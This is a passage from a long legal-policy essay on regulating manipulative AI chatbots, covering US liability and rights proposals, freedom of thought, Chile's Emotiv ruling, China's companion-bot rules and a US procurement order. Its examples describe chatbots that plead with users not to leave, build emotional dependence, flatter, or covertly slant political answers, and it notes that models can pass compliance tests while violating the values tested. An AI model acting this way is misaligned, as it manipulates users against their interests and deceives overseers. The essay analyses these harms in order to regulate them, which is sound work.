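Congress can also create rights by statute without changing the Constitution, which is the most practical of the proposal's suggestions about rights. The proposal would combine these rights with safety regulation, including independent audits of training data, impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. The rules could differ between a general chatbot and one that gives medical advice, and public grants could help smaller developers comply. With such regulation, injured people would not have to find out how a system works before anyone checks whether it is safe.

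The last part of the framework deals with lawsuits over harm that regulation failed to prevent. It suggests strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the company was at fault. It also favors the "presumption of causality" in a proposed EU directive, since withdrawn, which would have let a court assume that an AI system caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise. The presumption would help Riley more than strict liability, because Riley can already point to the company's refusal to close the account as evidence of fault.

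The proposal would also let companies defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable precautions and followed good industry practice. This defense gives companies a reason to test their products, but it also makes liability depend on fault again, which the system was supposed to avoid. A careful company would still escape liability, and the main change would be that it had to prove it was careful.

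### How equality and privacy became enforceable

The proposal's own precedents show how much work it takes to turn a value into an enforceable right. The Fourteenth Amendment promised equal protection in 1868, but it restrained only the states. Congress passed a law against private discrimination in 1875. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1883 because it regulated how individuals treated one another, without reference to anything a state had done, as Heritage Foundation's *State Action* recounts. Congress based the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on other powers, including its power over interstate commerce, according to a guide by PolicyRisk.

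The Civil Rights Act of 1964 could be enforced because it specifies the kinds of businesses and institutions it binds and the grounds on which they may not discriminate, such as race and religion. A court can apply it without deciding what equality means in general.

Research helped make the case for these changes. The psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark used dolls to study how Black children saw themselves, and found that segregation and prejudice made them feel inferior. Their work contributed to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and to the later legislation. The experiments on chatbots could also help make the case for new laws, although so far they have mostly measured how many points people's opinions shift and how many extra seconds they spend chatting.

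Privacy followed a similar path. The legal scholar Ryan Calo distinguished the feeling of being watched from the use of someone's information against them, and Danielle Citron developed the idea of sexual privacy. California's legislators drew on this kind of scholarship for a privacy law that gives consumers rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of some of its uses. A regulator doesn't need a theory of privacy to check whether a company has respected these rights, for example by deleting a file.

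Specific rules also leave gaps. The civil rights laws list places of public accommodation, which courts mostly understand as physical, and this is one reason the laws would not cover SecretEdu. Congress could add apps to the list, but would have to keep updating it as products changed.

### Whether autonomy can follow the same path

For autonomy, a possible equivalent of deleting a file is opting out. Cheong and colleagues mention the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets people opt out of algorithmic recommendations, and connect it with cognitive liberty, a proposed right to control one's own mental experiences. An opt-out makes sense for a video feed because the videos are still there without the personal ranking. But a chatbot influences people through its answers, so the only complete opt-out is to stop using it.

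A statute that merely prohibited companies from violating autonomy would be hard for courts to apply. Judges would have to choose between competing definitions of manipulation, and companies would learn which one applied only after someone sued them. Sunstein's worry about a vague and overbroad right applies fully here. The proposal describes turning such values into rights as a "formidable undertaking" for which lawyers will need help from other disciplines, and it does not draft a right to autonomy.

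Other proposals would prohibit specific conduct. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes prohibiting undisclosed promotional content in affectionate or personal conversations with a chatbot. A court could apply that rule by asking whether a message was promotional and whether the company had disclosed that it was. But the rule would not help Riley, because nobody was trying to sell Riley anything during the conversations.

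Since the 2024 paper, Cheong has also made a narrower proposal. The Berkman Klein Center's *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes her view that the law should create "targeted rights and protections" for intimate relationships with AI, on matters such as privacy, medical decisions and caregiving, while keeping marriage for humans. State legislatures are also proceeding piece by piece, and introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

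Values also conflict, sometimes within one person. The proposal lists both autonomy and well-being as at risk in Riley's case, but a right to autonomy might have helped the company. Riley is presumably an adult who chose the service and wanted to keep it, and closing the account at the family's request would have overridden that choice. Obsession may already have undermined Riley's autonomy, but a judge would then have to decide when attachment to a chatbot stops being a person's own choice, and the framework gives no test for that.

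Differences between communities are just as difficult, but the proposal does address them. The law would set only minimum standards, based on values that a society broadly shares, and companies could go further. Public institutions would set those standards because companies are not democratically accountable, and each country could reach its own conclusions. The 2023 draft adds that a survey covering 63 societies found wide agreement on the importance of benevolence and self-direction.

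This is a reasonable answer to the charge that law would impose one complete morality on everybody. It is less helpful for writing a rule, because people who agree on a value can disagree about what follows from it. In the paper's example, privacy law has supported state control over babies' names in France and gun ownership in the United States. Democratic control is also risky, because a government with the power to define values for AI may prefer its own.

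Finally, a plaintiff who sues in US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Congress cannot remove this requirement by creating a new right. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked people's files to suggest that they might be terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose files had never been sent to anyone else could not claim damages for the error, even if the agency had broken the law. A court might similarly find that a user whose opinion moved by three points has no concrete injury.

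The remedy is also a problem, because a court cannot restore a person's earlier beliefs. It could order the company to stop the manipulation, or award a fixed sum, as Illinois law allows for violations of biometric privacy. A regulator would not need to show a personal injury to act, which is a strong reason to let both a public agency and private plaintiffs enforce any new right.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

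Martin Skladany, another American law professor, has made a proposal that avoids having to define manipulation. His 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, calls for "datarails", legal limits on what developers may put into a model's training data. The limits would exclude research in neuroscience and behavioural economics, including work on framing, loss aversion, anchoring and herd behaviour. He hopes that a model trained without this research would be less able to exploit the weaknesses it describes.

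Skladany argues that controls on output always lag behind users, who keep finding ways around them, and that subtle manipulation is hard to recognize in a single answer. A developer, by contrast, can inspect a data set before training begins. Governments could enforce the ban by demanding documentation and random samples of the data, trying to extract the forbidden knowledge from finished models, and paying outside hackers to do the same. He would allow exceptions for some medical, public health and educational systems.

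He anticipates the objection that developers cannot make existing models forget, and answers that retraining is expensive but possible. He also grants that a model might learn human weaknesses by itself from the way people write to each other, but he considers this a future possibility that does not excuse doing nothing now.

That second objection is more serious than he allows. Novels and ordinary messages are full of guilt trips, so a model can learn to produce one without being trained on papers about loss aversion. Chatbots also learn to flatter from the ratings people give their answers, and datarails would not change that process. In the political experiments, the most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Removing psychology from the training data would probably do little to weaken that strategy, and it would leave a chatbot less able to warn a customer about a salesperson's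 tricks.

Under the proposal, regulators would still have to decide which texts count as research on human weakness, and whether that includes a marketing textbook or a newspaper column about impulse buying. Those questions are easier than whether a conversation was manipulative, because inspectors could answer them from the text alone. But a company could pass the inspection and still sell a chatbot that pleads with people not to end the conversation.

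### The framework and the two examples

As Cheong and colleagues describe existing law, the woman in the companion example is worse off than Riley. She has depression but no physical injury, so a product liability claim would probably fail. Cheong and colleagues want the law to take account of intangible harm, and presumably they would let her sue for the depression alone.

If so, the presumption of causality would help her a great deal, because the company would have to show that her illness came first or had another cause. She might still have to persuade a court that the pleading was part of the product's design. De Freitas, quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, says that some of these cues are "so social they don't register as design features". Instructions to the chatbot to keep conversations going would be good evidence that the pleading was a design feature. The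 company could still try to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions, but its case would not be very convincing if its own logs showed the pleading.

Safety regulation might have helped her sooner. Before the chatbot's release, an auditor could have sent it a few hundred goodbye messages and seen how it answered, without needing an agreed definition of autonomy.

The opinion example is like SecretEdu without the violence, and existing law offers no remedy. The liability reforms add little, because a presumption about what caused a harm is useless when there is no harm. The authors also recommend the theory of disparate impact from civil rights law, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it has much worse results for a protected group, whatever its purpose. That kind of proof would suit a shift in opinion that shows up only in averages, but it depends on comparing groups,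 and the assistant in this example gives every user the same slant.

A new statutory right could cover the opinion example only if Congress restricted true statements about tax because of how a company had selected them. A duty to disclose political tuning would be much easier to write, and an auditor could check the disclosures against the company's instructions and training records. Disclosure might also reduce the persuasive effect, since ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased, but the duty would not stop the provider from taking a side.

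## The right to freedom of thought and Chile's constitutional protection of the mind

Cheong and colleagues wanted the United States to create new rights, but international law already protects freedom of thought. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) lists it ahead of freedom of conscience and religion. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined, made the right binding. It covers thought on any subject, including politics and science. Lawyers have mostly used Article 18 to protect religion, and no treaty defines "thought" or explains what counts as interfering with it.

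### An absolute right with few cases

Under human rights law, a state may restrict expression by law where this is necessary, for instance to protect public safety or the rights of others, but it may not restrict thought at all, even in a national emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has ruled out "any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, according to *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on freedom of thought and AI from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

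*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), the UN's first detailed study of the right, draws four possible elements from case law and scholarship. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur, or independent expert, on freedom of religion or belief. The first three elements are that people may keep their thoughts to themselves, that no one may punish them for a thought, even one wrongly attributed to them, and that no one may change their thoughts by impermissible means. States may also have to provide conditions in which people can think freely, such as access to information, though Shaheed found it uncertain what this would require.

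Impermissible ways of influencing people's thoughts include coercion, such as threatening to keep them out of school or work unless they change their beliefs. They also include altering the brain directly without consent, for example with forced medication. A growing number of scholars also count manipulation, which works through a person's own psychology.

Courts have rarely ruled on the right to freedom of thought. With one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee has decided complaints about it under other rights. The possible exception concerned a South Korean prison system that offered better treatment to inmates who gave up their political opinions. In *Freedom of Thought and Conscience and the Challenges of AI*, the comparative lawyer Andrea Pin finds that judges have mainly dealt with indoctrination, punishment for particular thoughts and forced medication. The softer manipulation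 that AI makes possible has received hardly any legal analysis.

### Telling manipulation from ordinary influence

Shaheed starts from the fact that people influence each other's thoughts all the time. Parents coax children into eating well, and governments nudge citizens towards organ donation. The Covenant's drafters did not want its ban on coercion to apply to "moral or intellectual persuasion". To tell manipulation from influence of this kind, Shaheed suggests looking at four factors in each case:

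- whether the person freely consented to the practice, knowing what it involved
- whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the intended influence
- whether the influencer used greater power to promote one narrative and exclude others
- whether the influence was meant to cause harm, or did.

Some of the experts he consulted think a violation requires harm, while others think harm only makes a violation worse. The weight of each factor can also change with the setting. Unequal power might matter most when a platform filters what children see, while a court might insist on harm in a case between parent and child.

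These factors combine ideas that the philosophers treat as rivals. The concern with hidden influence resembles Susser and colleagues' view, and the concern with harm resembles Sunstein's. Shaheed therefore avoids choosing a single definition, but he does not say how many factors must be present, or how strongly, so a company could not tell from his list whether its chatbot was lawful.

In *Freedom of Thought* (2024), Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull propose a longer test, which ODIHR reproduces. Some of its factors suit chatbots better, such as how long and how intensely someone was exposed, whether the practice exploited weaknesses known from the person's data, and whether the person could in practice say no. Alegre and Shull want the Human Rights Committee to adopt the test in a general comment, the Committee's formal guidance on what the Covenant means.

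### Why an absolute right is hard to apply

When someone claims that a state has violated an ordinary right such as privacy, a court asks first whether the state interfered with the right and then whether the interference was justified. If the right is absolute, the court asks only the first question, because nothing can justify an interference.

In Sunstein's example, a health official says that a tiny risk has tripled in order to frighten people into taking precautions. If the campaign interferes with freedom of thought, it is unlawful no matter how many lives it saves. A judge who thinks the campaign is reasonable can therefore allow it only by finding that it did not interfere with thought.

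Judges can avoid such results by limiting the right to protection against threats, indoctrination and forced medication. This keeps the right absolute but does little about chatbots. *UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Religion or Belief Consultation* (2021), by the digital rights group Access Now, reads the right more broadly. It supports banning practices that harm these freedoms by influencing people's thoughts "without their knowledge or consent", and mainly targets surveillance-based advertising. Taken literally, the principle might also prohibit Minnesota's accurate message about how many residents paid their taxes, if recipients did not realise why the state had sent it.

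The meaning of "thought" causes a similar problem. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, reserves the word for mental products with substantial content and excludes emotions and preferences. Under her definition, a chatbot that made users feel guilty would not affect their thoughts until it changed their beliefs. Others object that emotions are part of thinking. Some experts would broaden the term to include diaries and search histories. Conversations with a chatbot would presumably qualify too, but because thoughts are protected absolutely, the police could then never read them, even with a warrant. Shaheed notes that extending absolute protection this far would complicate criminal justice.

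His four factors avoid both extremes, but they reintroduce balancing. A court that weighs harm, power and consent to decide whether an influence was manipulative is doing much the same thing as a court that asks whether an interference was justified. The right is still absolute in name, but a government can argue that its influence was too mild or too useful to count as manipulative.

Another solution is to give people absolute protection against only the most serious intrusions on the mind and leave the rest to privacy law, which allows balancing against other interests. ODIHR describes academic proposals of this kind. Their criteria for separating the two groups include how severe the mental effects are, how vulnerable the person is, and how much control people keep over their thoughts afterwards. This seems more workable than applying one absolute rule to everything from brainwashing to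 advertising. Most chatbot cases would then probably fall under the weaker protection of privacy law.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Manipulation* (2024), the Lithuanian legal researcher Eglė Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė would restrict manipulation by AI only when it harms individuals or the public. Her approach leaves most everyday persuasion unrestricted. It also gives up much of what is distinctive about freedom of thought, which protects people even when they have suffered no other harm.

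### How the right reaches companies

The Covenant binds states, not companies. In the United States, the state action doctrine usually bars constitutional claims against companies. International human rights law goes further by requiring states to protect people's rights as well as respect them. The Human Rights Committee said in 2004 that this duty includes protecting people from private persons and businesses.

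A user therefore cannot sue a chatbot company under the Covenant, but she can complain that her government failed to restrain it. She would have to try the national courts first, and could then go to the Committee only if her country accepts individual complaints. The Committee's decisions are not enforceable like court judgments. Her government could reply that it had taken reasonable steps, since the Covenant lets it choose a ban, a disclosure rule or some other measure.

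The right is therefore most useful as a reason to legislate. ODIHR recommends that the OSCE's participating states pass AI laws based on human rights and routinely carry out human rights impact assessments that consider freedom of thought as a right of its own. ODIHR also wants ethics training for developers, changes to school curricula, protection for independent media, and more work at the UN to clarify the right. It calls for immediate regulation of chatbots that simulate relationships or deal with mental health, including bans on certain uses. But it does not draft a ban or say which test of manipulation a legislature should choose.

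The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has been more direct. Shaheed notes that in 2021 it urged states to identify the digital practices that manipulate children's thinking, define them in law and ban them, though it left the definition to each state.

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, declared that personalised algorithmic persuasion may significantly affect people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions. The declaration imposed no duties. The Council's 2024 convention on AI requires the states that ratify it to take measures to respect individual autonomy, but they can choose the measures, and the convention makes exceptions for national security. Neither text contains a specific rule about what a chatbot may say.

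For now, most companies are bound by whatever national law exists. Radsch (2026) argues in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that chatbots have no duty of loyalty to their users and face no basic prohibition on mental interference. This is accurate for most of the world, though it overlooks the EU's ban on some manipulative AI.

Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that a state might use a duty to create good conditions for thought as an excuse for propaganda or for controlling information. That risk is small for a law that stops chatbots from pleading with users who try to leave, but it would be large for a law that requires chatbots to give people a healthy view of politics.

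### Proposals for new rights

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued that existing human rights law might not be enough once companies and governments could record and alter brain activity outside hospitals. Besides cognitive liberty, they proposed three new rights. Mental privacy would protect information about the brain from unauthorised collection and use. Mental integrity would protect people from harmful interference with their brain signals. Psychological continuity would protect a person's identity from changes made without consent, such as a personality change caused by brain stimulation.

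The central idea of Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) is cognitive liberty, which she defines as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It would let people use or refuse technologies that alter their minds. She would establish it largely by updating the interpretation of the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. This fits her narrow definition of thought, because the right to privacy can protect emotions and preferences without making that protection absolute.

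Critics reply that existing rights already cover the mind. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, in *Novel Neurorights* (2022), opposed a set of proposed "neurorights" partly because they encouraged rights inflation. He and others fear that human rights in general lose some of their force when advocates declare a new one for each new technology. A new right also starts without case law, which is already the main weakness of freedom of thought. And if a country adds a right to mental privacy, a company may argue that the older right to privacy never covered the mind.

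Cognitive liberty can also be an argument against restricting chatbots. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that regulators and companies treat emotional attachment to AI as a mistake by the user, without showing that it is one. They worry especially about neurodivergent people, who may know what a chatbot is and still find the relationship valuable. OpenAI's retirement of its model GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 people. Bye and Kuhlmann object that commentators treated users' distress as proof of unhealthy dependence.

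They accept that companies which simulate affection for profit can exploit people. Their argument is strong against a rule that bans adults from having companion chatbots, but much weaker against one that stops a chatbot from pleading with someone who has decided to leave, since that rule supports the user's choice.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2021, Chile added a paragraph to the article of its constitution that protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect their life and integrity. It also instructs the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

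The first major test of the amendment began when Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to initiate it, bought an Insight headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The headset's sensors record the brain's electrical activity. Girardi accepted the company's terms and used the free version of its software, which did not let him export his recordings. Emotiv stored them in its cloud. He argued that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance and the sale of his brain data, and that the company kept data for research even after a user closed an account.

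Emotiv answered that he had expressly consented and that the dangers he listed were hypothetical. It said it anonymised the research data, which therefore counted as statistics and fell outside Chile's data protection law.

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. It held that anonymising the data was not enough, because Chilean law requires specific consent to scientific research, and a customer does not give that consent merely by accepting a product's terms. The court also said that the authorities should examine such technology before anyone sells it in Chile.

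Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* says the court found that Emotiv violated Girardi's rights by storing his data. In the judgment, however, the court found that the violation was the sale of the headset without all the necessary authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. Girardi did not have to prove that anyone had misused his recordings.

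The court found violations of psychological integrity and privacy. Girardi had also relied on the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience, the claim closest to freedom of thought, but the court did not base its decision on it. The ruling gives some support to critics of new rights, because the constitution already protected both integrity and privacy before 2021. Still, the judges treated the new paragraph as a direct command to protect people and as a reason to take brain data especially seriously.

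The remedy was narrower than Girardi had asked for. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to evaluate the headset and make sure its sale and use complied with the law. It did not order the company to rewrite its privacy policy for all Chilean users or to stop sales until it had done so.

In its evaluation, the health authority concluded in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and that it therefore fell outside the authority's usual powers. The authority had already told the lower court that the headset needed no authorisation. A bill to put the amendment into practice has passed Chile's Senate, but in April 2026 a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it. According to Stanford Law School, it remains unclear which regulator should supervise the scores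 and profiles that software derives from brain signals in non-medical products.

Despite these gaps, Chile's approach has one advantage over the American one. Girardi brought a constitutional claim directly against a private company and won.

### From brain data to conversation

Users tell a chatbot what they fear and want, which is often more revealing than a brain recording and requires no headset. Shaheed's report describes brain-reading technology as far less accurate outside the laboratory and reportedly unable to decode thoughts that researchers have not defined in advance.

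The Chilean amendment's protection of information that comes from brain activity is more naturally read as covering measurements of the brain and what software works out from them. Read literally, the phrase would also cover everything people write, and the amendment would no longer give special protection to anything. Under the narrower reading, a stress score calculated from a headset's readings might have constitutional protection, while the same score calculated from someone's messages would be protected only by ordinary privacy law.

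Rules about brain data also address a different wrong from manipulation, because they restrict what a company may learn about a person, not what it does to the person's thinking. The two are connected, because a chatbot can store what a user confides and use it later. But a chatbot that stores nothing could still make its user feel guilty about leaving. Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity has a similar limit, because it concerns direct interference with brain signals, not conversation.

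UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding, and it concentrates on technology that interacts with the nervous system. A draft that ODIHR cites also covered tools such as voice analysis and eye tracking when companies use them to infer mental states. That could matter for a chatbot that infers from a user's tone of voice that she is lonely, but much less for one that reads the word "lonely" in her message.

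The general part of Chile's amendment is more promising for chatbot users because it requires all technological development to respect psychological integrity. A claimant could rely on it without showing that anyone had recorded her brain activity, though the Emotiv ruling does not settle whether she would win.

### The right and the two examples

Shaheed's factors give different results for the two invented cases:

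| Factor | Companion example | Opinion example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She chose a companion, but not one that pressures her to stay | Users chose an assistant, but not its political slant |
| Concealment | The pleading is open, but the business motive may not be | The slant is hidden unless the provider discloses it |
| Unequal power | The company controls the character and may store what she confides | One provider can favour one side in conversations with a million people |
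| Harm | Money, friendships and health | No measurable harm |

The companion example may well count as manipulation. The harm is serious, and under Alegre and Shull's test, it also matters that the pressure lasted four months and that the user may have found it hard to say no. It is probably not coercion, because the chatbot pleads with her but does not threaten her. The company would point out that she could see the pleading and kept coming back. Whether that amounts to free consent depends partly on her state of mind, which depression may have affected. She would also need evidence that the pleading, and not something else in her life, changed her behaviour.

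Even if she proved all this, her claim under the Covenant would be against her government for failing to protect her. In Chile she could try a constitutional claim against the company. If the court followed the Emotiv ruling, it might order the company to delete her conversations and ask regulators to examine the product. Deleting the conversations would stop the chatbot from using what she had confided, but would not return her 1,200 euros or treat her depression.

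The opinion example is closer to what freedom of thought is meant to protect, because it concerns political beliefs. On the view that harm is not essential, the claim does not fail for lack of a bill or a diagnosis. Shaheed reports a related precedent in which Spain's Constitutional Court found that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to voters, threatened the constitutional principle of ideological freedom. He also cites experiments in which the order of search results shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more, an influence that depends more on selection than on false statements.

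But the assistant in the example uses no personal profiles, and everything it says is true. If a slanted selection of true statements violates an absolute right, many newspapers and campaign leaflets violate it too, and freedom of expression could not justify them. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the influence as persuasion, at least if the provider had disclosed the slant. If the provider had hidden it, the state could meet its duty by requiring disclosure, without deciding which view of the tax question people should hear.

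The answer would be clearer if the government had secretly ordered the slant. The state itself would then be influencing citizens' political opinions, so no one would have to show that it had failed to restrain a company.

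## Values that governments prescribe to AI models in China and the United States

The Chinese and US governments now tell companies which values their language models should express. China does this for services offered to the public, while the US government does it for the models it buys. Both publish their demands, but chatbot users can't easily tell whether those demands have changed an answer.

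### From core socialist values to a pass rate

China's general rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the mainland public, but not companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom.

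That list is too general to test a chatbot against, but the clause has force because of a procedure called filing. Before release, companies must file with the cyberspace authorities any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them in that year.

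A Chinese national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what a generative AI service should be able to show. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing system, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with state bodies including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

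The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and spreading pornography or false and harmful information. Another nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Under the standard, a chatbot upholds core socialist values by avoiding forbidden content. It includes no test of whether a chatbot supports democracy or freedom, although both are on the official list of those values.

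Companies then have to meet these thresholds:

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
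| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The main question bank must include at least 50 questions on each values risk and each kind of discrimination, and the company must update it every month. People check one sample of answers, and keyword-matching or text-classification software checks another.

The requirement in the last row of the table prevents developers from passing by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. Its question bank has to cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. But the answers must still avoid harming the national image, so the safest reply is the official view or something bland. A fluent answer that leaves out awkward facts fits Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation better than a refusal does, because a refusal at least lets users know that the subject is off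 limits.

Companies must also detect illegal or "unhealthy" input from users and suspend people who keep entering it. A user who thinks through a forbidden idea with a chatbot therefore risks losing access to the chatbot.

### What a pass rate leaves out

These numbers make a vague value enforceable, since an official can check a score without having a theory of socialism. But a model can pass while often violating that value, because the 90 per cent threshold applies to all the risks together. In the smallest permitted question bank, about a fifth of the questions would concern core socialist values. A model could answer half of those unacceptably and still reach 90 per cent if all its other answers were acceptable. I doubt that a regulator would approve such a model, but to reject it the regulator would have to rely on its own judgement rather than the test.

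The standard suggests that companies improve a model with a bank of risky questions and then test it again. If the test questions closely resemble those in the bank, a high score may show only that the model has learned to handle that kind of question. CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

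Manipulation is not among the 31 risks, which is the biggest gap for this subject. The closest listed risk is endangering someone's mental health. A tester who asks a companion chatbot 1,000 separate questions would probably not discover that it pleads with people every evening when they try to leave.

### China's rules for companion chatbots

China has since written separate rules for AI companion bots. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), gives emotional dependence as the main reason for them. It cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people.

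The draft covered almost any human-like AI that interacted with people emotionally. The final rules apply only to "continuous" emotional interaction and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education when these involve no such interaction. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates the text and compares the two versions.

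Article 8 prohibits providers from catering to users excessively, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and so damaging their real relationships. It also prohibits them from using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has "psychological" rather than "emotional" manipulation. The rules define neither manipulation nor an unreasonable decision, and both prohibitions seem to require some harm to the user. A regulator would therefore have to link what the chatbot wrote to harm suffered by a particular person, which the experiments on persuasion suggest is hard.

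Other articles are much easier to apply. A provider must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and remind anyone who continues for more than two hours to watch the time. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must repeat, in a pop-up or something equally conspicuous, that the content comes from an AI. When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving.

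The final version weakened the draft's duty to bring in a human. The draft would have required an employee to take over the conversation in an emergency such as a threat of suicide. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that providers now have to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. They must do the same if they discover that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss. For less urgent distress, the chatbot itself must offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help. The final version strengthened protection for children by completely banning virtual partners and relatives for minors. New York's law also addresses chatbots' relationships with minors.

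A company can hardly notice extreme emotions or dependence without analysing what people tell the chatbot. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft rules directed providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. Under the final rules, companies may not pass conversations to third parties without consent or a legal basis, and they normally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. Even so, a company that follows the rules will learn which of its users are lonely or desperate, and this information would also be useful to a manipulator.

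Fines under China's rules for AI companion services are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm, unless another law sets a different penalty. The authorities can do a company far more harm by stopping it from registering new users or, in serious cases, ordering it to close the service.

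Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported in early July that ByteDance and Alibaba were already withdrawing the characters users had created on their chatbots, although the rules did not yet apply. Some of these companions may well have been manipulative, but withdrawing them all also took companions away from adults who valued them. Bye and Kuhlmann complained of the same loss when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

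The companion rules also require adherence to core socialist values. The article that prohibits emotional manipulation begins by prohibiting content that goes against these values, and training data must satisfy them too. The same authority therefore uses one article both to protect Chinese users from emotional manipulation and to control a chatbot's political opinions. The draft also required training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* questioned how a company could put such a requirement into practice, and the final version dropped the phrase.

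### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on matters such as race and gender. The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy.

Under the principle of truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the principle of ideological neutrality, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgements or can readily find them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, a choice that can itself be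 partisan. Cheong and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the law to protect diversity and equity.

The order also prohibits models that "manipulate responses" in favour of a dogma. Manipulation here refers to what a developer does to the answers, which differs from the philosophers' sense of the word. An agency can therefore look for it without finding out how the answers affected any reader's thinking.

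The White House budget office, which directs how agencies buy technology, issued the detailed instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum by the office's director, Vought (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies and requires new contracts for language models to include the two principles. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise.

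Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters, and the vendor's own tests for bias. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government, which would reveal any changes made for China's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

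Unlike the Chinese standard, the memorandum sets no pass rate and prescribes no question bank. It mentions one kind of test, in which the vendor gives the model pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, the vendor might ask for the best case for a tax rise, then the best case against it, and compare the answers.

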